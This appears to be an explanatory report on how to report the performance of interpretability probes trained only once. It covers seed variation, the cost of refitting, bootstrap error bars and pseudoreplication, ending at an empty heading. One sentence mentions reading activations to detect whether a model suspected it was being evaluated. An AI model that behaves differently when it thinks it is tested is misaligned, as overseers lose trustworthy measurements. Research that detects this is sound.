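# Reporting a probe trained only once: what a single run shows and how to make the claim checkable

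## Probes, training runs and seeds

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In a language model, they form a list, often a few thousand numbers long, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Researchers call each list a hidden state. A probe is a second model trained on these activations to predict or describe something, such as the tense of a sentence or whether an answer is right. The model that produces the activations is the base model.

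Probes are among the most common tools for studying language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. It cautions that a high score shows only that the activations contain the information, which the base model may not use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) surveys much of the large literature debating this distinction. This report is about whether training a probe again would give the same result, a simpler question that arises even when nobody disputes what the probe reads.

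### What goes in and what comes out

The probe in *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a language model's answers, is about as simple as probes get. The researchers pair each question once with a correct answer, labelled 1, and once with a wrong one, labelled 0. They run both through the base model and save the hidden state of the last token at each layer. Then they fit a separate logistic regression to each layer. For a hidden state h, the probe returns

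p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training means finding the w and b whose outputs best match the labels. What comes out is one number, the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The researchers keep the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on a development set, a batch of examples they reserve for such choices.

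AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In *HARISSA* (2026), a system in which language models on local devices check their own answers, a probe on the hidden state after the answer had an AUROC of 0.83 on the medical benchmark MedQA. It therefore scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 83% of the time. A probe on the hidden state before the answer had an AUROC of 0.63.

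Some probes are far bigger. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) wanted to track a language model's benchmark scores during training without spending about an hour each time generating its answers. Their best design, the Submodel probe, is itself a small language model. Each of its layers takes in the hidden states of the matching layer of the base model, and the last layer outputs the estimated chance that the base model will answer a given prompt correctly. On one checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) of the open model OLMo 3 7B, the probe averaged 0.789 AUROC over six benchmarks, compared with 0.581 for a linear probe.

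Liu and colleagues also ran zero-shot tests of their probes on later checkpoints. A zero-shot test applies a trained probe, without further training, to data, tasks or checkpoints it was not trained on. A probe they trained at step 200,000 scored 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so it can stay high even when the probe's predictions are too high. In another experiment, they added heavy random noise to a checkpoint's weights, and its actual success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, but AUROC stayed above 0.75 because the probe still ranked the easier prompts above the harder ones.

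### Inside one training run

A training run is one execution of a training procedure and produces one set of weights. Chance affects the run at several points, some of them before training itself begins.

First, the labels depend on random sampling. A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Liu and colleagues sampled between 4 and 16 answers per prompt, depending on the benchmark and the stage of training, and used the share of correct answers as the label. To compute AUROC, they counted a prompt as a success if at least half its answers were correct. If the base model has a 40% chance of solving a prompt on each try, the binomial probability that at least four of eight answers are correct is about 41%. Sampling the answers again would therefore produce somewhat different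 labels for training and testing, even with the same prompts and base model.

Then someone divides the examples into a training set and a test set. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) shows the effect of this choice by repeating it over 50 random splits. Its linear probe reads the last token of a programming prompt and predicts whether the code the model is about to write will pass its tests. The AUROC across the splits was 0.881 ± 0.008. Many benchmarks come with a fixed split, so chance entered only once, when someone built the benchmark, and every later user works with the same split.

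Next the probe needs initial weights, normally small random numbers. These hardly matter for a regularised logistic regression, because its error has a single lowest point, which a well-behaved fitting routine reaches from any start. The error of a probe with several layers has many low points, and different starts lead to different ones.

Training shuffles the examples, divides them into small batches, and adjusts the weights after each batch. A different order changes the adjustments and usually the final weights. Many procedures also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step so that the result does not depend on only a few of them. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists initial weights, shuffling, batch order and dropout among the factors that change a model's final performance.

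The last source of randomness is the arithmetic, because computers round the result of each addition and the sum of a long list therefore depends very slightly on the order of adding. A graphics processor performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) describes this kind of randomness as partly irreducible, since scores can differ between runs on identical data, settings and hardware.

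A seed is the number that sets the starting point of a program's random number generator, so the same seed always yields the same sequence of draws. In an ordinary training script, it fixes the initial weights, the data order and the dropout. It fixes the split only if the script makes the split, and the sampled labels only if someone also seeded the generation of the answers, which may have happened weeks earlier in a separate job. It does not control rounding on the graphics processor or changes in hardware and software. Popović, Arvan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions*, retrained text-simplification systems and made the same distinction, classing the seed as an "arbitrary" factor and library versions and the run-time environment as "incidental" ones.

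The seed governs several choices, so changing it changes all of them together. Seed variation, the spread of results across runs that differ only in their seed, is the combined effect of those choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) measured the sources of variance one by one on several tasks and found that redrawing the data changed scores the most. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. A researcher who changes only the seed, keeping the same split and labels, may therefore miss the largest source of variance.

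### Three things called reproducibility

With the seed, the code and the data, a second person can run the script again and get nearly the same number. Whether that makes the result reproducible depends on the definition used. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces how the terms became confused. For the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data. The Association for Computing Machinery published definitions in 2016 that reserved the word for a different team getting the result with its own software and materials.

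*What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) avoids the dispute over terminology by distinguishing three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means that a study gives enough detail about its procedures and data for someone to repeat them exactly. For a probe, that covers the code, labels, split, settings and seed. Results reproducibility means that an independent study, following the original procedures as closely as possible, gets the same results. For a probe, another group would sample its own answers, train its own probe and get a similar AUROC. Inferential reproducibility means that an independent replication, or a reanalysis of the original study, leads to the same conclusion. The second group might use a different probe architecture and get a different AUROC, but still conclude that a probe can substitute for the full benchmark.

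AI research often falls short on the first of these. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 918 empirical papers from leading venues between 2022 and 2024. About 70.5% had published code, and 6.7% of the code links were dead or led to nothing. They also cite two earlier estimates, 50% and 63.5%, of how often attempts to reproduce AI and machine-learning studies succeed.

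A published seed helps with methods reproducibility but does little for other kinds. Hagmann and colleagues go further and warn that a field that pursues exact re-runs by removing every source of variation can only draw conclusions about one training configuration on one test set.

### The trained probe and the method

That objection rests on a distinction that *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) draws for BERT, a language model that thousands of papers had studied using the same few released checkpoints. The paper separates the artifact, one trained model, from the procedure that made it: the architecture, the training data, the method for setting initial weights and the quantity that training minimises. Findings about the artifact need not hold for the procedure. To let others check whether they do, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT 25 times with different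 initial weights and data order.

The same distinction applies to probes. A claim about the trained probe concerns one set of weights, while a claim about the method concerns what the training procedure will produce when someone runs it again. Sellam and colleagues write L(s) for the expected score, over the whole population of test items, of the model that seed s produces. The first claim is about L(s) for the one seed used, and the second is about the average of L(s) over all the seeds that could have been used. In practice the second claim is also about the spread around that average, because the next person to train a probe will get the result of a single seed, which may differ from the average.

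Which claim matters depends on what the reader plans to do. A laboratory that plans to use the exact file it tested needs to know how good that file is, and can ignore how other seeds turned out. A reader who plans to train a probe on another model can't use the file and has to rely on the method.

Research papers often use the same name for a trained probe and for its design, so "the Submodel probe is effective" may refer to either. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write of validating the effectiveness of "several probe architectures", which is a claim about designs, but their evidence is the scores of particular trained probes. They report in the results that the probe from step 200,000 still scores about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. In the conclusion, they write that "a probe trained on previous checkpoints can reliably forecast the performance of future checkpoints", which extends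 the claim from one probe to any probe trained this way.

The researchers trained Submodel probes at seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, and all seven probes scored between 0.751 and 0.778 on the final checkpoint. But the main results give a single score for each pairing of probe and checkpoint, with no spread over seeds, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between two probes comes from the checkpoint and how much from random variation between training runs.

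### How the single run became normal

Criticism of single-run reporting predates large probes. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017), Reimers and Gurevych tested two leading systems for finding names in text. The systems had published scores of 91.21% and 90.94% on F1, a measure that combines missed names and false alarms, and the makers of the first had claimed a significant improvement. Reimers and Gurevych reran the first system 86 times and the second 41 times, changing only the seed. The second system had the higher median, 90.81% against 90.64%, and none of the first system's reruns reached its published score. They accepted that fixing the seed would let others reproduce a score, but saw no justification for preferring one seed to another, and proposed that researchers compare distributions of scores.

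Henderson, Islam and colleagues made the same point that year about systems that learn by trial and error, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and one split doesn't show how often such a gap would occur, but it does show that an average of five runs can mislead. They also criticised papers that averaged fewer than five runs or picked out the best ones. Every paper they reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out.

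Reporting a single run had become common practice in computer vision by 2021, when Picard published *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. He says the practice began when computing power was scarce and finds it understandable that people then preferred one result to none, but he objects that the confirming runs never followed. He trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap he considers large enough to pass for a publishable advance.

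The standard deviation in the same experiment was only 0.23 points, so a seed chosen blindly will probably give a fairly typical score. Picard worries more about seeds selected for their scores. This can happen across a field without anyone intending it, because researchers adjust a model, rerun it and keep what improves the score, and reviewers favour higher numbers. He asks researchers to vary the seed, and the data split where possible, and to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

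Training a linear probe more than once is a modest request, because refitting a logistic regression to saved hidden states takes little computing. A probe with many layers of its own takes much more computing to train, so limited computing power is a reasonable excuse for training it only once.

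## What makes a probe expensive, and what a second run would cost

How far that excuse reaches depends on which part of the work is expensive, because a second run need not repeat all of it.

The work has three parts. The first is producing the data: researchers run the base model over the training inputs, save its activations and label each input. Labelling takes almost no work when a benchmark already lists right and wrong answers. It can take far more compute than training the probe when the base model has to write several long answers to every prompt to measure how often it succeeds. Some labels take human time. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and cybersecurity specialists chose and labelled many of the examples. The second part is fitting, or training, the probe. The third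 is evaluation, in which researchers run the trained probe on test inputs and score it.

If every run uses the same data, k runs cost

C(k) = C_data + k(C_fit + C_eval)

where C_data is the cost of the data, C_fit the cost of one fit and C_eval the cost of one evaluation. A second run adds only C_fit + C_eval. Someone who spent a month collecting labels and an hour fitting the probe can truthfully call the whole experiment too expensive to repeat, and could still fit the probe twenty more times in a day.

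The formula assumes that the researchers kept the activations. Storing them is easy for a linear probe. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, takes up 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so the last-token states of 30,000 prompts at one layer fit into about 250 megabytes. If a probe reads every token at every layer, one prompt of 1,000 tokens in a 32-layer model produces about 262 megabytes, and 30,000 such prompts produce nearly 8 terabytes. Researchers may then prefer to run the base model again during each fit, which moves the compute for the activations from C_data into C_fit, where it is multiplied by k.

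### A probe in place of a benchmark

Liu and colleagues built probes to track a language model during its training. For the base version of OLMo 3 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, generating and marking benchmark answers took 0.78 hours per checkpoint. Running a probe took 0.05 hours, or three minutes, because it reads only the prompts and needs no written answers.

The study compares three kinds of probe. The linear probe fits a linear regression to the hidden states of each layer and averages the layers' predictions. The Submodel probe is a separate, small language model. The LoRA probe adapts the base model to predict its own success, using low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices alongside the model's frozen weights. Training these matrices changes the hidden states, so a LoRA probe cannot use hidden states saved beforehand. As a further baseline,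 the researchers predicted success from the base model's loss on the prompt, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

For the base version they used six benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), BBH (reasoning), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Together these supplied about 29,500 training prompts. The base model answered each one eight times, giving about 236,000 answers for a single checkpoint. For two later versions of the model, one that follows instructions and one that reasons at length before answering, they added AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

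On the checkpoint at step 800,000, the LoRA probe averaged 0.676 AUROC, well below the Submodel probe's 0.789. The loss baseline averaged 0.580, about the same as the linear probe. The Submodel probe did best on HumanEval (0.916) and worst on MMLU (0.674). Liu and colleagues then trained Submodel probes at several checkpoints of other models and tested them on the same or later checkpoints. Average scores ranged from 0.725 to 0.751 on the instruction-following version, from 0.778 to 0.813 on the reasoning version, from 0.747 to 0.769 on the larger OLMo 3 32B, and from 0.716 to 0.786 on Apertus-8B, an open model from a different developer.

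### Four more fits

The paper counts preparing a probe as collecting the data and fitting the probe once. It reports how long each step took for each version of OLMo 3 7B, so it is simple to work out how long preparation would take with five fits instead of one.

| Version | Data collection | One fit | Four more fits | Increase in preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 h | 2.5 h | 10.0 h | 119% |
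| Instruction-following | 35.5 h | 2.6 h | 10.4 h | 27% |
| Reasoning | 112 h | 2.6 h | 10.4 h | 9% |

Data collection takes 19 times as long for the reasoning version as for the base version, even though Liu and colleagues sampled only four answers per prompt, instead of eight, on the six shared benchmarks. This is mostly because the model writes long chains of reasoning. The fitting time hardly changes, because the probe takes only the prompt as input.

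"Too expensive to repeat" fairly describes the 112 hours of answers but not the 2.6 hours of fitting. Four more fits take about ten hours in both cases. They add 119% to the base version's time and 9% to the other's only because the base version's first run was so much shorter.

Evaluation adds little time. Testing four more probes on one checkpoint would add 12 minutes for the base version. To score a probe, the researchers also need the model's actual success rates on the test prompts, and the 5.9 hours cover only the training prompts. But the model has to answer the test prompts only once, because every later fit can reuse the answers.

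These figures are hours of running time. The study's appendices describe the graphics card, a model with 48 gigabytes of memory, but do not give how many cards were used for these hours. If data collection ran on eight cards and fitting on one, the extra fits would be an even smaller share of the total card-hours than they are of the running time in the table.

Extra fits reduce the compute saving that makes the probe attractive. With one fit, the base version's probe starts to use less compute in total than ordinary evaluation at the twelfth checkpoint. With five fits, of which the user keeps one, that point moves to the twenty-sixth. For the reasoning version, the extra fits delay it by at most one checkpoint. A laboratory that only wants a working monitor needs just one fit. The other four are for finding out how reliable the method is, and one group can run them on behalf of everyone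 who uses the method afterwards.

Generating answers takes so long that Liu and colleagues used only 10,000 of MMLU's nearly 100,000 training questions, even for a single run. They blame the probe's weak MMLU score on this shortage. They also tried using 20% of the data, which would cut data collection for the base version to roughly 1.2 hours. The MMLU score rose from 0.674 to 0.682, while the MBPP score dropped from 0.782 to 0.625. They describe the overall decline as slight, which is hard to reconcile with the MBPP result. With only one score per condition, chance may account for part of the drop.

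### What a refit leaves out

Five fits on the same stored data measure variation across seeds but not variation in the labels, because every fit learns from the same sampled answers.

If the model's true chance of solving a prompt is p, a label based on n answers has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a prompt with a 40% chance of success, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.17 with eight answers and 0.24 with four. The reasoning version therefore has noisier labels on most benchmarks, and its labels also take the most compute to sample again. Much of this noise may average out over tens of thousands of training prompts, but refitting the probe on the same labels cannot confirm this.

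Measuring the variation from labels directly requires producing the data again for every run, so the total becomes k(C_data + C_fit + C_eval). Leaving evaluation aside, five complete repeats for the reasoning version would take 573 hours, compared with 125 hours for five fits on one set of labels. The objection that repeats take too many resources is therefore a serious one here, although there are less demanding ways to estimate part of the variation. A researcher who has the resources only for the refits can still report them, provided the paper says that the labels stayed fixed.

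The time required multiplies again when a results table covers several probes. In the table that tests how well Submodel probes carry over to later checkpoints of the base version, seven probes produce 35 scores. Each score takes a three-minute evaluation. Each probe takes a 2.5-hour fit and needs labels from its own checkpoint, because checkpoints answer the prompts differently. Adding a row to such a table therefore takes much longer than adding a column. At the published rates, the seven probes took about 41 hours of data collection and 17.5 hours of fitting, and four more fits of each would take another 70 hours.

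The study reports 24 Submodel probes across Apertus-8B and the three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Fitting each of them four more times would take about 244 hours, or ten days of continuous running, if Apertus takes as long as the base version of OLMo. This estimate excludes six probes on the 32B model, for which the study gives no times, and all the LoRA probes. Ten hours of extra runs is a modest request for one probe, but five seeds in every cell is a much larger one.

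Comparisons between designs on a single checkpoint are easier to repeat, because all the designs can learn from the same labels. Liu and colleagues tested versions of the Submodel probe that read only the first 8 or 16 of the base model's 32 layers. The 16-layer version averaged 0.773 and the full version 0.789, a gap small enough that how to interpret it depends on how much the scores vary across seeds. Fitting each version four more times would take at most 20 hours and require no new answers from the base model.

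### Probes with an expensive fit

For some probes the fit itself dominates, and storing the labels saves little.

Training the Gemini probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones. The probes are small networks that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the standard training set holds only 3,175 examples. For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues load all the activations into the processors' memory once and take 1,000 training steps, each on the full dataset. With prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fit, even on a large cluster, so the software has to keep swapping them in from the host computers.

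The extra expense of training on long prompts led to a large improvement. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of attacks hidden in long prompts when trained only on short ones, and 1.3% when trained on both. Its overall error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, fell from 3.53% to 2.38%. But Kramár and colleagues got nearly the same overall error, 2.53%, by training a probe with a different design on short prompts alone. They found the design with AlphaEvolve, a system that searches automatically for better programs.

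Whether a 22-fold increase is affordable also depends on the starting figure. Kramár and colleagues write that they trained all the probes in their main results table, which includes the long-prompt one, on 100 seeds each. A laboratory of Google DeepMind's size could evidently still afford 22 times the cost of a very small network.

Activation oracles are much larger. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as whether the text that produced them expresses a positive sentiment. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the software rescales an activation and adds it to the oracle's hidden state. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. Some of these ask the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations, which requires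 no hand labeling because the text itself supplies the answers.

One run took 10 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. With Llama-3.3-70B, it took 90 hours on the newer H200. Karvonen and colleagues call this "computationally inexpensive". At those rates, four more runs would take 40 processor hours for Qwen3-8B and 360 for Llama-3.3-70B.

A later project shows that repeats are practical at the smaller scale. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training recipe one element at a time and trained several of the variants with three seeds each. In one comparison, the average score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310 when they replaced the original questions and answers with a new set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new questions, which had to be paid for only once because all three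 seeds could use them. Each run used 50 million tokens, compared with 65 million in the original recipe. Bauer and colleagues don't report processor hours, but they say they used "multiple seeds where compute allowed", so compute did limit how often they repeated runs.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a dictionary it learns. Training takes more compute as the dictionary and the number of activations grow, so a large autoencoder can be a substantial project. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one to compare with their own method, but the main text gives neither the training compute nor the number of runs.

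Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. It uses two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The first model learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to a better reconstruction.

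For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each, or 576 processor hours. This excludes an earlier stage in which both models learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. During the reinforcement learning, the reconstructions went from capturing 38% of the variation in the activations to 71%. Four more reinforcement learning runs would add 2,304 processor hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the full procedure may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. They do not state in the main text how many times they trained the Gemma version.

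Stored data helps much less here than it does with Liu and colleagues' probes. Every run can reuse the summaries and the starting activations, but the model being trained generates the descriptions, so each run needs new ones. Several runs could start from the same pair of models after the summary stage, which would save time but leave any variation from that stage unmeasured.

Evaluation also takes a lot of compute, because the finished autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated, they read 50 activations from each transcript. This produced roughly 25,000 tokens of description per transcript, which another language model then had to grade. Each additional autoencoder would require the same amount of generation and grading.

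## What an error bar from one run measures

A paper can report an error bar for a probe trained only once, because the probe's performance varies across the many items in the test set. That error bar is usually accurate for the trained probe, but it is too small for a claim about the method, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Two sources of error

Let θ be the method's average score, taken over all seeds, where L(s) is again the true score of the probe that seed s produces. The researchers never see L(s) itself, because they have only n test items and another n would have given a slightly different result. So

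observed score = θ + (L(s) − θ) + test-set error

Across seeds, the run's deviation L(s) − θ has a standard deviation of σ_run. The test-set error has a standard deviation of σ_item/√n, where σ_item describes how much results vary from one item to the next. If the researchers train k probes with different seeds, test them all on the same n items and average the scores, the variance of that average is about

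σ_run²/k + σ_item²/n

With one run and n test items, the variance is σ_run² + σ_item²/n. Even a million test items would shrink only the item term, so shrinking the run term requires more runs.

A single run gives n results for estimating σ_item, but it can't be used to estimate σ_run. The usual variance estimate for k runs adds up the squared deviations from their average and divides by k − 1. With one run, both the sum and the divisor are zero, so the estimate is undefined. An error bar that includes only the item term in effect sets σ_run to zero. Sellam and colleagues decline to make any claim about the variance of a model that exists as a single checkpoint. To compare such a model with a method that has many seeds, they recommend computing an interval for the method and reporting where the model's score falls relative to it.

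### Resampling the test items

In the item term for accuracy, each item counts as 1 or 0, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. AUROC depends on pairs of items, which makes its formula more complicated, so researchers often use the bootstrap instead.

To compute a bootstrap error bar, the researcher runs the probe once over the test set and saves each output with its label. A program then draws as many items as the list contains, at random and with replacement, so some items appear several times and about 37% not at all. It computes the AUROC of this sample and repeats the process, say, a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand AUROCs estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a 95% interval. Each sample imitates a new test set collected from the same source.

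Every stored output came from one set of weights, and this loop does not train another probe, so the thousand AUROCs differ only in which items they include. The interval therefore describes L(s) for the one seed the researcher used.

Sellam and colleagues extended the procedure to cover seeds and called it the Multi-Bootstrap. Each round draws seeds from the trained models and items from the test set, then averages the drawn models' scores on the drawn items. If there is only one seed, every draw returns it, so the method reduces to the ordinary item bootstrap. Their proof covers scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy, and they conjecture that the result extends to AUROC.

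They tried it on two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. One continued the training of 25 existing models on text with swapped pronouns, and the other trained 25 new models on such text from the start. Bias, measured as a correlation over 60 occupations, was lower in the new models (0.192) than in the existing models after their extra training (0.256). Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is too high to support a claim that the new models were less biased.

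### How much wider the interval gets

Suppose a probe classifies 80% of 500 test items correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. Suppose also that the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, a figure chosen for illustration because measured values differ greatly between probes. The total standard deviation is then √(3² + 1.8²) = 3.5 points, and the 95% interval for the method's average is about ±6.8 points.

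| Test items | Standard error from items | 95% interval, items only | Total standard deviation | 95% interval, items and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 5.8 | ±11.4 |
| 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 3.5 | ±6.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | ±1.1 | 3.1 | ±6.0 |

Leaving out the variation between seeds does the most harm when the test set is large. With 5,000 items, the published interval looks very precise but is less than a fifth as wide as it should be for a claim about the method. With 64 items, the interval is already so wide that including this variation changes little.

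In the 500-item case, the difference between two runs tested on the same items has a standard deviation of at least 3√2, or 4.2 points. Roughly four in ten readers who retrained the probe would therefore get a score outside the published ±3.5, even though that interval was computed correctly.

These intervals assume that errors follow a normal curve. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) relies on that assumption for test sets of more than about 100 items, so 64 is somewhat small. If a probe gets 51 of 64 items right, the normal formula gives a range from 70% to 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more accurate for small samples, runs from 68% to 88%. The difference is small compared with the width of either range.

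### Pseudoreplication

Using an item-based error bar to support a claim about a method is what ecologists call pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) applies the term to experiments in which researchers measure one treated unit many times and analyse the results as if they had treated many units.

In the central example, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake rot at a different rate one metre down than ten metres down. The researcher puts eight net bags of leaves at a single spot one metre deep and eight at a single spot ten metres deep, then checks after a month how much has decomposed. A significance test on the bags is legitimate, but a positive result shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

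For a probe, the depth corresponds to the method, the spot to the training run, and the bags to the test items. Five hundred bags at one spot would give a very precise rate of decay for that spot but no information about other spots at that depth.

Taking more measurements on the same unit doesn't help because they all share whatever happened to that unit. Hurlbert describes studies of fish growth that keep all the fish for one treatment in a single tank, where a small spill of formaldehyde affects them all. An unlucky set of initial weights can likewise lower a probe's results across the whole test set. Wang shows algebraically that noise averages out over questions only if the seed acts independently on each question. That holds for the seed used to sample a model's answers but not for the seed used to train the model.

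Hurlbert checked 176 ecological experiments published from 1960 onwards and found pseudoreplication in 48, nearly half of those that used significance tests. Another 34 also lacked repeated treatments, but he did not count them because they used no significance tests. In his account, the error is a combination of design and analysis that does not suit the hypothesis. By that standard, researchers who train one probe and bootstrap the test items make no error if they claim only that this particular probe scores well.

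Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstanding hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Twenty years after his original paper, Hurlbert pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments allow a valid test of treatment effects. But the case against item-based error bars for methods doesn't depend on the term "pseudoreplication". Anyone can measure σ_run by training the probe again, and if σ_run is large, the published interval will miss the method's average far more than 5% of the time.

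### Comparing two methods

Many papers aim to show that one design beats another. If both probes take the same test, the researcher can compare them item by item, which Wang recommends because it makes the test more sensitive at no extra cost. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Probes tend to fail on the same hard items, so the covariance is usually positive and the variance falls.

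Suppose probe A gets 400 of 500 items right and probe B gets 420, a lead of 4 percentage points. If the researcher treats the scores as coming from two separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points and the p-value is about 0.10. But suppose both probes were tested on the same items, and B alone is right on 40, A alone on 20, and the two agree on the remaining 440. The paired standard error is then 1.5 points and the p-value is about 0.01.

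That is good evidence that these weights for B are better than these weights for A. For the two methods, with one run of each, the variance of the difference is

σ_run,A² + σ_run,B² + σ_d²/n

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Pairing reduces only the item term. If each method has a seed variation of 3 points, the standard error rises to 4.5 points and the p-value to about 0.38, so a lead of 4 points is unremarkable.

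Giving both designs the same seed will not usually help. It removes part of the run terms only if a seed that is good for one design is also good for the other. Sellam and colleagues could expect this when they applied a change to existing BERT models, because each changed model shared most of its training with its original. But two probes with different architectures use the same random numbers to set different weights.

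Wang ran item-based comparisons between language models that differed only in their training seed. If the seeds made no difference to the models' true scores, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 0.05 level. The share was higher on nq, a test of factual questions, and lower on hellaswag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Wang concludes that the spread between training seeds is a poor general standard for significance, since a seed whose training fails outright would produce a very significant difference. This is sensible advice for choosing between two finished models, but the nq result is a reason for caution when choosing between two methods. A test that finds a significant difference between two runs of one method could just as easily find one between single runs of two equally good methods.

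### Seeds that look lucky

Even when researchers repeat the training, the spread they observe between runs reflects more than seed variation. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best seeds passed 95%.

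Jordan then split the set of 10,000 test images in half and found that seeds that did well on one half did hardly any better than average on the other. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the second-half average by only 0.02 points.

Two networks can be equally good overall and still get different images wrong. On any finite test set, one of them will happen to have fewer of its errors among the images included. This luck belongs to a particular pairing of network and test set. It appears as a difference between runs but disappears on new images, so it is a form of test-set error. Jordan estimates the genuine seed variation by subtracting it:

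σ_run² ≈ V − (1/n²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Here V is the observed variance between runs, and qᵢ is the share of runs that get item i right. The sum is the variance that would appear if each run's errors on different items were independent. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the formula reduces the standard deviation from 0.149 points to 0.033.

Many probes choose between two classes. For that case, Jordan derives that the part of the variance between runs that comes from the test set is about the error rate divided by 2n. The derivation requires the trained networks to be calibrated as a group. For example, among the items that 30% of the networks put in a class, about 30% must belong to it. The formula closely predicted the spread on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, but a given probe may not meet the calibration requirement.

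If it does, a probe with a 20% error rate on 500 items will show a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs even when every run is equally good. If a researcher trains such a probe several times and observes a spread of 3 points, the variation due to the seed is closer to √(3² − 1.4²), or 2.6 points. Combining the full 3 points with the item-based error would count some of the test-set error twice and give a total of 3.5 points instead of the correct 3.2. With 64 items, the standard deviation between equally good runs would be 4.0 points.

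Jordan's result partly supports reporting a single run. When training is long and stable and the test data resemble the training data, one seed may be about as good as another, and the item-based error bar then comes close to describing the method too. The result also weakens the case for training many times and keeping the best seed, since most of that seed's advantage would disappear on new data, and the score used to select it would still be inflated.

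But you cannot tell from one run whether training was stable in this sense. When Jordan stopped the CIFAR-10 training after four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and nearly all of it, 0.52, was genuine. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The genuine standard deviation was only 0.21 of the observed 0.80 points for the smaller model, but 2.08 of 2.24 for the larger one. Genuine variation also grew when the test images differed in kind from the training images, as sketches differ from photographs.

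A large probe such as the Submodel probe has more in common with a fine-tuned language model than with a small image classifier. The two BERT models had the same task and training settings and still came out differently, so it is unsafe to assume that such a probe is one of the stable cases.

### Sampling during evaluation

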